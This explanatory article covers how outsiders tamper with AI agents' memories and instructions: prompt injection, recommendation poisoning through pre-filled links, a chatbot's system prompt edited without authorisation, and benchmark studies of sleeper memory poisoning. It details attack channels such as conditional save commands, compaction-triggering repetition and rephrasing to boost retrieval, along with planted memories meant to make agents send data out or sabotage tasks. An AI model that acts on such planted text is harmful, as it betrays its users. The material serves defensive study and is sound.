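# Tampering with an AI's memories and programming: how it is done through data channels, how it is detected and how systems are secured

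## Where an AI system keeps its memories and its programming

An AI assistant built on a language model depends on stored の numbers it learned in training, the program code around it, the instructions its developer wrote, and the notes it has saved about its users. Tampering means changing any of these without authorization. It is mostly a computer security problem, and it has become more pressing as developers connect language models to mailboxes, web browsers and file systems. Each connection is a data channel, a route for outside content to reach the system, and strangers write much of that content. How much an outsider can change through a data channel, and how long the change lasts, depends on where the system stores what was changed.

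### The model, the agent and the harness

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by an integer. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. It computes each token using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The model retains nothing between one call and the next, so *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which set out the CoALA framework, calls language models "stateless".

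An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. The software that connects them is called the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness combines the user's request and other text into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model then either gives a final answer or requests a tool, for instance to run a command on the user's computer. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a message for the user, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

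The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to supply the earlier context each time. Codex resends the whole conversation at every step, with the old prompt as the exact beginning of the new one. A web page that the agent fetched in the third step is therefore still in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the harness has shortened the record since. According to Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?*, the harness also checks whether the agent has permission to take an action before the action goes ahead.

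### Six places that hold state

The weights store most of the model's abilities. A developer sets them in training and can adjust them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. An ordinary conversation does not change them. Nobody can read a fact or a rule directly from a file of weights, which is one reason it is hard to find a backdoor, behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only on a certain trigger.

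The harness code is ordinary software that programmers can read. It contains the templates for building prompts, the procedures that carry out tool calls, and the permission rules.

The system prompt and its configuration files also hold part of an AI system's programming. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer or operator places before every conversation. Codex takes its base instructions from a file on the user's machine if the user has named one, and otherwise from the text that OpenAI supplies for the particular model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, relies more on such files. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a set of text files defines the agent's behaviour, and one of them, which describes its personality, values and style, is added to the model's input at the start of every session. Anyone who can edit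 that file can change how the agent behaves without changing its code.

Tools and saved skills are a fourth place. The model receives each tool as text giving its name, description and parameters, so the description also influences what the model does. Some tools run on other people's servers. Codex can reach these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation. A skill is a saved procedure that the agent loads when a task seems to call for it. Users install some skills, and some agents write their own.

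The context is all the text available to the model at one time. Its maximum length is called the context window. When a conversation approaches that limit, the harness compacts it, replacing it with something shorter. A person can read most of a context but not always all of it. In Codex, for example, the compacted record includes an encrypted item that the user cannot open, which carries over the model's "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation.

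The last place is the memory store, the files or database in which an agent keeps information between sessions. OpenClaw has an unusually simple one. Its *Memory overview* describes one file for lasting facts, preferences and decisions, which loads at the start of a session, and a dated file of notes for each day. The files are plain text, so the user can open and correct them in any editor.

| Place | Who may normally write to it | How long a change lasts | Can a person read it? |
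|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or a customer who fine-tunes the model | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | No; the file holds only numbers |
| Harness code | The developer, through new versions | Until the next version | Yes, given the source code |
| System prompt and configuration | The developer, the operator, often the user | Every session until someone edits the text | Yes, for whoever has access to the files; users may not see the provider's part |
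| Tools and saved skills | The developer, the user who installs them, the outside provider of a tool, sometimes the agent | Until someone removes or updates them | Mostly; the code of a remote tool stays on its provider's server |
| Context | The harness, which adds what the user types and what the tools return | Until the session ends or the harness compacts the text | Mostly; some items may be encrypted |
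| Memory store | The agent, the user, and the harness through automatic saving | Across sessions, until someone deletes or replaces the entry | Yes if it is text; hardly if it is a numerical state |

Far more people can add to the context than to the system's other stores of memories and programming, since any web page or email that a tool fetches becomes part of it. The context is temporary, which limits the harm from tampering, but the agent draws on it for most of what it saves to the lasting memory store.

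A longer context window improves recall within a session, but its contents do not carry over to the next session on their own, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*.

### What an agent remembers, and how

Researchers usually sort an agent's lasting memories by what they are for. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) use three types in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a preference or a company rule. Experience memory holds records of what the agent did and how it turned out, so that it can repeat successes and avoid failures. Procedural memory holds sequences of steps to follow for certain kinds of tasks. They consider procedural memory the riskiest because it directly governs what the agent does, while facts only inform its reasoning.

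CoALA makes much the same division using names from psychology: semantic memory for facts, episodic memory for experiences, and procedural memory. It defines procedural memory more broadly, to include both the weights and the agent's own code. Under either definition, an agent's procedures are hard to survey. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) describes them as largely implicit in the weights or scattered across prompt templates, skill libraries and workflow scripts. CoALA warned in 2023 that letting an agent write to its procedural memory is much riskier than letting it save facts, since a bad entry can introduce bugs or work against the designers' intentions. Developers have nevertheless built agents that write to their procedural memory. Hermes, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, turns completed tasks into skills and revises them after use.

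The categories also give little indication of how long a memory should last. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference but objects that it groups facts and experiences together under long-term memory and updates them the same way. A fact should stand until better evidence replaces it, while a record that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it turns into a lasting habit. Without this distinction, a memory store can keep an old remark as if it were established knowledge.

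For security, how a memory system writes and retrieves entries matters more than which category of memory it belongs to. Dash and colleagues describe a memory system as a triple, M = (S, W, R), where S is the store. The write function, W, takes the current context and produces an update to the store. The retrieval function, R, takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. The model receives only what R returns, and entries get into S only through W or when somebody edits the files directly.

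W can run on four occasions in their account:

- An explicit instruction says to remember something, and the agent stores what it was told.
- The system prompt contains a standing policy, such as saving whatever seems important, and the model judges incoming material against it.
- The context fills up or the session ends, and the agent condenses the history into a lasting summary.
- The agent has finished a task and turns the steps it took into a reusable skill.

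The instruction determines the content only in the first case, while in the other three the model selects what to keep and how to word it.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides writing to memory into two operations. Formation extracts candidate memories from recent events. Evolution then merges them with existing entries, resolves conflicts and discards entries of little use. An entry can therefore change after the agent has saved it, without any new outside input. The paper writes the agent's choice of action as *a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where π is the model's policy, *o* is what the agent observes, *m* is what it has retrieved from memory, and *Q* is the task. Whenever the agent consults its memory, what it retrieves is an input to its decision, alongside the request.

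This makes agent memory closely related to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages in a document collection and adds them to the prompt. Traditionally, other people maintain the collection, while an agent builds its memory from its own interactions with the world. Hu and colleagues concede that this distinction has blurred.

AI systems most commonly store memories as separate, readable units, which Hu and colleagues describe as transparent and easy to edit. Some instead store them in the model's weights or internal numerical states. An auditor can compare a text summary with its sources, but correcting a fact in a numerical state requires evidence about which update affected which later recall. The readable text may also omit information that affects a model's decisions. Lin and colleagues report a study in which a model made different decisions when it reused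 a saved internal state than when it recomputed that state from the same visible text, because the saved state carried traces of the setting in which it arose.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

A model receives all its input, including the system prompt, the user's request, retrieved memories and web pages, as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark the parts with role tags, which are special tokens that label a stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. The tags are also meant to establish how much authority each part has. A system prompt should take priority over a user's message, and the model should treat a tool's output as information rather than as instructions.

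The tags, however, are only more tokens. Older kinds of software are built to separate commands from content. Databases are the usual comparison. For decades attackers have typed fragments of SQL, the language of database commands, into the fields of web forms. A "parameterised query" prevents this attack because the database engine can never interpret the contents of a field as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. He explained that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and has no inherent distinction between data and instruction. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever close the gap completely.

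Prompt injection exploits this gap by placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction from the recruiter. This is called indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes something that will end up in it.

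A model can mistake data for instructions even when no one means any harm. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulated email program. The model had instructions to summarise some messages and not to act on requests in them. One message, a friendly note about a team event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent one.

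The same paper proposes a way to measure the problem. Let *g*(*s*, *d*) be the model's distribution of outputs when *s* is in the place for instructions and *d* is in the place for data. Take a small extra task *x*, the probe, and put it first in one place and then in the other:

sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and E averages over many examples. A model that joined its two inputs together would behave identically in both cases and score zero. Since outsiders often cannot obtain the full distributions, Zverev and colleagues also use a simpler test. They ask a model to judge the sentiment of a business report and insert a probe, such as a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of analysing it. The test considers only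 cases in which the expected word appears when the probe is in the instructions, and the score is the share of those in which the word does not appear when the probe is in the data. On 9,160 such items, no model they tested achieved high separation, and careful prompting and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful.

Those models are old, and developers have since trained newer ones to respect the ranking of roles. More recent evidence suggests that this training has not solved the problem. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured the internal signals of several models and found that they identify the source of a text largely by how it sounds, even when the tags mark a different source.

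### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Tampering is an attack on integrity, one of the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. The *information security* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, confidentiality as preserving restrictions on access and disclosure, and availability as timely and reliable access. Adding a false line to an agent's memory file breaches its integrity even if nothing leaks, whereas copying the file breaches only its confidentiality.

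Availability can fail even when no one is at fault. When OpenClaw's main memory file grows too long, the harness truncates the copy it puts into the context but leaves the file on disk intact. The missing lines are still correct and secret, but they do not reach the model.

Data is usually said to have integrity if only those authorised to change it have done so. For memory, Lin and colleagues also require that writing and rewriting preserve the information and authority on which later decisions may rely. A summariser authorised to edit the store can still turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which stored notes sometimes made a claim sound more certain than the user had. This is a serious loss of accuracy, but it is not tampering, because nobody exceeded their authority.

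### One email, from arrival to use

Suppose Marta runs the AI assistant OpenClaw and has given it access to her mailbox and calendar. Her dentist emails her that the practice has moved to 14 Mill Lane. The message is stored on a mail server, and nothing in the assistant has changed.

Marta asks for a summary of her new mail. The harness builds a context from the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the main memory file, the recent daily notes and her request. The model outputs a request to use the mail tool. The harness runs the tool and appends the result to the context, so the practice's message is now in the same sequence of tokens as Marta's request.

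The model writes the summary. Its standing instructions are to save what seems important, so it also requests a second action, and the harness adds the dentist's new address, 14 Mill Lane, to Monday's notes. The write function W has run under a standing policy, without a request from Marta. If the conversation had grown long enough for compaction, the model would have had another chance to save the address, because OpenClaw by default first inserts a silent turn with a reminder to store important context.

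When the session ends, the context disappears, including the email, but the note stays on the disk. During the week, the agent may move the line into the main memory file, as it sometimes does with material that looks worth keeping.

The following Monday, in a new session, Marta asks the assistant to put her check-up in the calendar with the address. If the line has reached the main memory file, it loads at the start of the session. Otherwise it is in a dated file, and the agent has to search for it, because only notes from the current day and the day before load automatically. OpenClaw can match meaning as well as exact words, so a search for "dental appointment" can find a note about a dentist. Either way, the line enters the new context, and the model fills in 14 Mill Lane without opening the email again.

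Everything has worked as intended, but the line in the notes gives the address without its source, unless the agent happened to record it. Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, and that agents retrieve entries without checking. OpenClaw's documentation advises recording the source of a note where it affects trust, and an optional extension keeps claims together with their evidence. The documentation also warns that memory "does not enforce policy", and refers users to permission settings for rules that must be enforced. If the receptionist had mistyped the house number, the calendar would now show the wrong address, which would look just as reliable as the right one, and Marta would have to find the original email to learn why.

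## Which changes count as tampering

Whether a change to an AI's memory counts as tampering depends on who brought it about and what the user had agreed to. Suppose Marta's assistant has the wrong house number for her dental practice in its notes. If the receptionist mistyped it, the notes are wrong but nobody has tampered with them. It would be tampering if a stranger had written to Marta in the practice's name and given the same wrong number, even though the line in the file would be identical.

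A change to an AI system is tampering when three conditions hold together:

1. It alters something that persists or that governs the system's behaviour, such as the weights, the harness code, the standing instructions, a saved skill or the memory store.
2. A party without the authority to make the change makes it or deliberately causes it.
3. Those who do have the authority have not knowingly agreed to it.

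NIST's glossary has a similar definition of *tampering*, an "intentional but unauthorized act" that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. The definition doesn't require the change to persist. It also doesn't mention agreement, presumably because a change that the right person has agreed to is authorised. For AI assistants, the condition about agreement is worth stating separately, because users often let the change in by their own actions, such as clicking on a link, without knowing what it will do.

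The word "causes" is needed because an outsider can poison an agent's memory without editing the file. The agent writes the entry itself, as it is designed to do. MITRE's *Memory*, part of the US non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, explains that users set memories through normal conversation, so an attacker can do the same by typing to the assistant or by prompt injection.

Intent here means intending to make the change, not intending harm. An employee who deliberately rewrites the live system prompt without permission has tampered with it, even if the new version is better. If an intern overwrites the live prompt because they think it is a test copy, that is a mistake rather than tampering.

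### Persuasion, error, lies and updates

A user who argues a model out of its first answer changes only the context, but persuasion can also change what an agent stores in memory. Suppose a user asks an agent to research bicycles and keep notes, and the arguments on a manufacturer's web page convince the agent to record that brand as the best choice. This is still persuasion, because the user sent the agent to read such pages and draw conclusions. It would be tampering if the page contained text meant to make the agent store the brand as the user's own preference, because the user never agreed to let manufacturers set their preferences. The distinction is less firm than for a human reader, because language models do not reliably separate claims to weigh from instructions to follow.

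Ordinary error does not meet the second condition. The receptionist did not mean to put anything false in Marta's notes, and an assistant that summarises badly does not mean to write anything false either.

A lie told within one conversation usually fails the first condition. A man who tells a chatbot that he is a pharmacist to get a dosage has deceived it, but the system is the same afterwards. However, MITRE's *Thread* describes malicious instructions that last for the rest of a chat thread, which may extend over several sessions. Several people may also share a thread, as when an agent takes part in a workplace's Slack channel, and one person's message can then affect how the agent deals with everyone else. That is better classed as tampering, although nothing has reached the memory store, because the change lasts beyond the exchange and affects people who had no part in it. The same goes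 for a customer who gives a shop's service agent a false refund period, hoping that it will save this as shop policy and apply it to others.

An update from a developer with the authority to issue it may replace every weight in the model, which meets the first condition. It doesn't meet the other two, so it isn't tampering, even if it makes the assistant worse. An attacker who slips a file into the same update channel has tampered with the system, whether or not the file improves it.

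Users are normally allowed to edit what an assistant remembers about them, even if what they write is false. A man who falsely tells his assistant that he is a vegetarian has not tampered with its memory. The case is harder when other people rely on the record. Suppose a company's assistant has noted that it warned a manager about an unpaid invoice, and the manager deletes the note. He had the authority to change his preferences but probably not to remove evidence of the warning. A user's authority can therefore differ between two lines of the same memory file, but anyone who can edit a plain text file like OpenClaw's can change every line.

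### A button that asks the assistant to remember

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prompt taken from the link. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were adding instructions to these prompts, asking the assistant to remember them as trusted sources or to recommend them first. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

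Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. (The report's introduction gives the figures as "over 50" prompts and 14 industries.) Every case involved a real business, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for these buttons. Its promoters promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

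These figures count attempts, because a link shows only what a company asked for. The researchers did not report how many assistants complied. They say the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported in Microsoft's Copilot. The number of companies doing this is probably higher than 31, though, because such links also appear outside email.

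If the assistant does save the request, the first two conditions clearly hold, because the entry affects later recommendations and the company has no authority over the visitor's memory store. The company might argue that the third does not, since the visitor clicked the button and could have seen the full link by hovering over it. But he clicked for a summary, which is not agreeing to a lasting preference for whoever wrote the page. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which arrives without "clear user awareness or informed consent". If the button had been clearly labelled as also asking the assistant to favour the company, clicking it would have been knowing agreement, and storing the same sentence would not have been tampering.

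Role tags don't help much here because the link puts the company's request in the box where the user types, so the model receives it as if the user had written it.

In the most aggressive examples, the prompt contained complete marketing copy, with a list of product features for the assistant to remember. All of it may have been true, but none of the three conditions concerns truth, because the user loses control over what his assistant takes into account whether the planted statement is false or merely one-sided. For example, a competitor might plant an accurate report that a product was recalled five years ago but omit that the manufacturer has since fixed the fault. Fact-checking the entry would not reveal an error.

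A company that publishes one-sided but true advertising for anyone to read has not tampered with an agent's memory if the user asked the agent to collect information and the agent chose to save the claims. The case is harder when a company writes a page specifically so that agents will save its claims, but includes no instruction to save them. The company then intends to change the agent's memory, and whether the user has agreed to that change depends on how broadly one interprets the request to collect information.

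### An employee changes the system prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. Newsday (2025) mentions exchanges about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service.

xAI published an explanation, which VentureBeat quotes in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May there had been an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies, and it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

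The statement does not say who made the change. Newsday attributes it to an xAI employee, which fits the promise of new checks on staff. If that is right, it was tampering by an insider. The employee evidently had the technical means to edit the system prompt, which governs behaviour, but avoided the review that could have authorised the edit.

This verdict depends on xAI's own account of what it had authorised. VentureBeat notes that the company gave no names and did not explain how the change got past its approval process. If a senior manager with the power to approve the edit had done so, it would have been a company decision rather than tampering.

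An earlier incident, from February 2025, is less clear. Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. According to Newsday, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. The change was tampering if xAI required confirmation. If employees were normally allowed to edit the prompt on their own judgement, it was a bad decision within the employee's authority.

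In July 2025 xAI partly blamed antisemitic posts by Grok on a passage in Grok's system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the passage did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. Without a complete history, people outside the company cannot easily tell an unauthorised change from an authorised one it later regretted.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act covers something close to tampering. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model produce errors. The duty falls on the company that provides the system, and the paragraph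 does not itself prohibit tampering.

Article 15(5) is broader than the three conditions in that it covers an input that tricks a model into a single wrong output, even though the system is unchanged afterwards. It is narrower in other respects. An xAI employee who edits xAI's prompt is not obviously a third party. A lawyer could dispute whether the pre-filled links behind the "Summarize with AI" button are a vulnerability, since they are an intended feature of most major assistants. The paragraph also does not mention stored memories, so poisoning them would have to come under its general wording.

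In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read Article 15(5) as covering deliberate attacks and Article 15(4) as covering unintentional errors and faults, which is much the same distinction as that between tampering and ordinary error. They object that this distinction fits badly with the EU's older Cybersecurity Act, which counts both as cyberthreats, even though a certificate under that act can count as proof of compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. They also find these requirements too vague for engineers to know what they must do.

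None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An assistant that recommends accounting software would probably not be high-risk, so Article 15(5) would not cover most of what Microsoft found.

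### Who holds the authority

The AI Act refers to unauthorised parties, but Article 15(5) does not specify who does the authorising. By contrast, the Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), requires products with digital elements to protect data, commands, programs and configuration against modification "not authorised by the user", in the text reproduced by Danish Standards. Under the provision set out in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA*, which applies from 11 December 2027, a high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act's Article 15.

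It makes sense to give users authority over their saved preferences, but it makes little sense to give them authority over the weights of a model that runs on its developer's servers and serves millions of people. If a developer makes such a model curter or steers its political answers against its users' wishes, this is not tampering under the three conditions, because the developer has the authority to change its own model. The users may still have good reason to complain. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told reporters after the Grok incident that it is "awfully easy" for those in charge of these systems to manipulate the version of the truth they give. She worries that people with authority will abuse it. Defences against tampering do not address this problem, since a digital signature on the changed model would correctly show that the developer had approved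 the change.

Some would reply that people who rely on a system gain some authority over how it is changed, and that a developer's secret change to its political answers wrongs them just as an intruder's would. On that view, more changes by developers would count as tampering. The three conditions cannot resolve this disagreement, because they can be applied only after it is settled who may change what.

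In practice, the developer usually has authority over the weights, the operator over the system prompt and the user over the memories. This varies with the setup. A Codex user who supplies his own base instructions, for example, has authority over them. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on his own computer decides what happens to that copy, so the developer would be tampering if it altered the copy remotely without asking.

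Changes made by agents that write their own skills are also hard to classify, because owners often delegate authority to these agents without saying how far it extends. A developer that rewrites its users' saved memories may point to a clause in the terms of service they accepted when they signed up. But if clicking "Summarize with AI" is not knowing agreement to a lasting preference, accepting lengthy terms is weak evidence of such agreement too.

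## Planting false memories through material the AI reads

An outsider can get an agent to save a false memory by putting text where the agent will read it. According to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the security company Forcepoint demonstrated this in August 2026 with a travel assistant that had a browser tool and a memory for booking instructions. Forcepoint's web page looked like an advisory on emergency travel bookings but also contained text hidden from human visitors. The browser tool downloaded the whole page, and a separate program extracted all the text, visible or hidden, and passed it to the model. The assistant stored the hidden text as a useful fact. When someone later asked for travel advice, it recommended the fake provider named in that text.

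### Three steps that must all succeed

For such an attack to work, the agent must write the false content to memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this sleeper memory poisoning, because the entry can lie dormant for a long time between the first step and the second. The chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

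If each of the three steps works 80% of the time, the whole attack works only about half the time. A high rate of successful writes is therefore a poor measure of the harm, and it helps to check which steps a published "success rate" covers.

Planting a false memory gives the attacker one advantage over ordinary prompt injection. Injected text affects the AI only while it is in the context, whereas a false memory has to be written successfully only once. The attacker can then take down the web page and do nothing more.

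Pulipaka et al. and Dash et al. both assume an attacker who controls only some outside material, such as a web page, document or email. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory store, change the system prompt or send messages as the user.

He can still influence the second step. Many memory systems retrieve entries by similarity. They convert each entry and each request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and return the closest matches. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model rephrase each false memory up to 100 times. They kept the version closest to the questions a user might ask later, provided that another model judged the meaning unchanged. The attacker has to guess what the user will ask, but he doesn't need to know what the memory store contains.

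### How an attacker can use each write channel

Dash and colleagues' four occasions on which an agent writes to memory each give an outsider a different opening.

Models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so an assistant may treat a web page's request to remember something as if the user had made it, and store exactly what the attacker wrote. In a variant of this attack, the text tells the assistant to save the entry only after the user gives some common reply. Suppose Marta asks for a summary of a document that contains such text. The assistant summarises it and asks whether she would like more detail. When she says yes, it saves an entry she has never seen.

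If the system prompt contains a standing policy on what to save, the attacker doesn't need to ask the AI to save anything. The version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues examined had only vague criteria, such as whether information seems relevant or important. A false network manual that describes entering one's password on an outside website as standard procedure would meet these criteria as well as a true policy would. The attacker can also invent a record of an earlier task, in the same format as the agent's own notes, that includes one malicious step among the ordinary ones and ends in success. An agent that looks for precedents may then repeat the procedure.

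When models summarise their context during compaction, they tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance. An attacker can exploit this by making the same false claim several times in different words. He can also make the document long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context. Compaction instructions typically don't ask the model to separate what the user said from what it read in a document.

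The fourth channel is the saved skill. If an attacker gets an agent to take a hostile step during a task, the agent may save that step as part of a reusable procedure. When Hermes revises a skill, it treats steps that ran without error as validated. Dash and colleagues argue that later steps may come to depend on the hostile one, which would embed it more firmly with use. This is plausible given the design, but their tests cover only one follow-up session, so they don't show whether it happens.

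### Strong and weak signals

Dash and colleagues call an attack strong-signal if the text contains something a filter could recognise, such as a command to save, a condition that triggers a write, or a claim repeated throughout a document. A weak-signal attack contains only what looks like ordinary information. The false network manual, for example, differs from a real one only in being false, so a filter would have to know the company's actual policy to catch it.

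However, subtle attacks can be less likely to succeed. Pulipaka and colleagues compared different ways of wording the request to save a false memory, using 30 test cases for each wording. Direct requests succeeded about 96% of the time with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and 98% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When the text only mentioned the information in passing, the rates were 3% and 8%. With Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, 24% of the direct requests succeeded and none of the indirect ones did.

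These figures come from models that had to decide whether to call a memory tool. An agent that saves more liberally may store an indirect claim much more often, as Dash and colleagues found when they tested Hermes.

### Results for OpenClaw and Hermes

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases with tasks involving files, web pages, email, calendars, Slack messages, scripts and skills. In each case, the agent does a task that exposes it to hostile text, and the researchers then inspect its memory store for a false entry. In a separate session, they ask a question related to that entry and check whether the response reflects it. A language model judges both results, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements by hand.

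OpenClaw and Hermes both ran on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts and memory settings. Differences between their results therefore come from the design of the agents. The write rate is the share of cases in which the false content reached the memory store. The rate of later use is the share of those successful writes that the agent later retrieved and used. The "whole chain" columns in the table below multiply the two rates.

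| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later used | OpenClaw: whole chain | Hermes: written | Hermes: later used | Hermes: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim saved at compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
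| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Hostile step in a saved skill | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

On average, the whole chain succeeded in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. That is a factor of eight, whereas the agents' write rates differed only by a factor of two. Write rates also exaggerate the differences between some attacks. OpenClaw stored far more false entries from commands that waited for the user's reply than from direct commands, but it used those entries so much less often that the two attacks were about equally successful.

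Hermes is easier to poison than OpenClaw partly because its policy on what to save is much more permissive. This matters most in the weak-signal attacks, where Hermes stored 64.5% of the false facts and OpenClaw stored 8.3%. Hermes also compacts its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters, less than a page of text, so an attacker can easily trigger compaction.

The other difference is in retrieval. Hermes inserts a snapshot of its lasting memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false entry is in the context whether or not it is relevant. Dash and colleagues say that OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search for them. This partly conflicts with OpenClaw's own documentation, which describes a main memory file and recent daily notes that load automatically. The two accounts may concern different versions or configurations. In an installation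 that works as documented, false entries would reach the context more often than Dash and colleagues' explanation implies.

The researchers see a trade-off, because the features that make Hermes easier to poison are also meant to help it with long projects. They did not measure how much usefulness OpenClaw loses by saving less.

The two averages are better for comparing designs than for predicting what will happen to one user. The researchers tested only one model, and another might save more or less. For email, Slack and web browsing, they also gave the agent the hostile text directly, labelled as untrusted outside data, instead of having a tool fetch it. The label may have made the agent more cautious than it would be in real use, but the agent was also certain to receive the text, which an attacker cannot guarantee. Even 5% is a high rate for an attacker who can send the same email to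 thousands of people.

### One attack template, six models

Pulipaka and colleagues asked whether an attacker could reuse the same wording with any document and any false memory. To find such wording, they had one language model propose candidates while another analysed why the unsuccessful ones had failed. They ran this search against a small stand-in model, narrowed the candidates using two Claude models, and kept the best wording. They did not use the final test documents in the search.

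The test set had 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, program code and patents. In 500 of the pairs, the false memory was meant to affect what the assistant says. It might be that the user prefers a certain brand, holds a certain political view or has a certain illness. In the other 200, it was meant to affect what an agent does, for example by making it send data to an outsider or sabotage a task.

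The study tested six models under two arrangements. In one, the model saves memories itself with a tool. In the other, a separate memory manager follows the conversation and decides what to keep. The table gives the share of cases in which the false memory was saved with its intended meaning.

| Model | Speech: own tool | Speech: memory manager | Action: own tool | Action: memory manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
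| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Every model did better with a separate memory manager, but the attack still succeeded at high rates on most of them. The researchers also tried a simpler attack from earlier work, a fake user review at the end of the document. When the models used their own memory tools, this attack almost never worked on the two GPT models or Claude, but it succeeded in 62% to 79% of the speech cases on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek. An attacker would therefore not need an optimised template for those three models. Using documents in 20 other languages, with the attack text still in English, made little difference.

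All these rates are for models without added defences. Better instructions in the system prompt reduced the rates greatly for some models and much less for others.

### Related and unrelated requests

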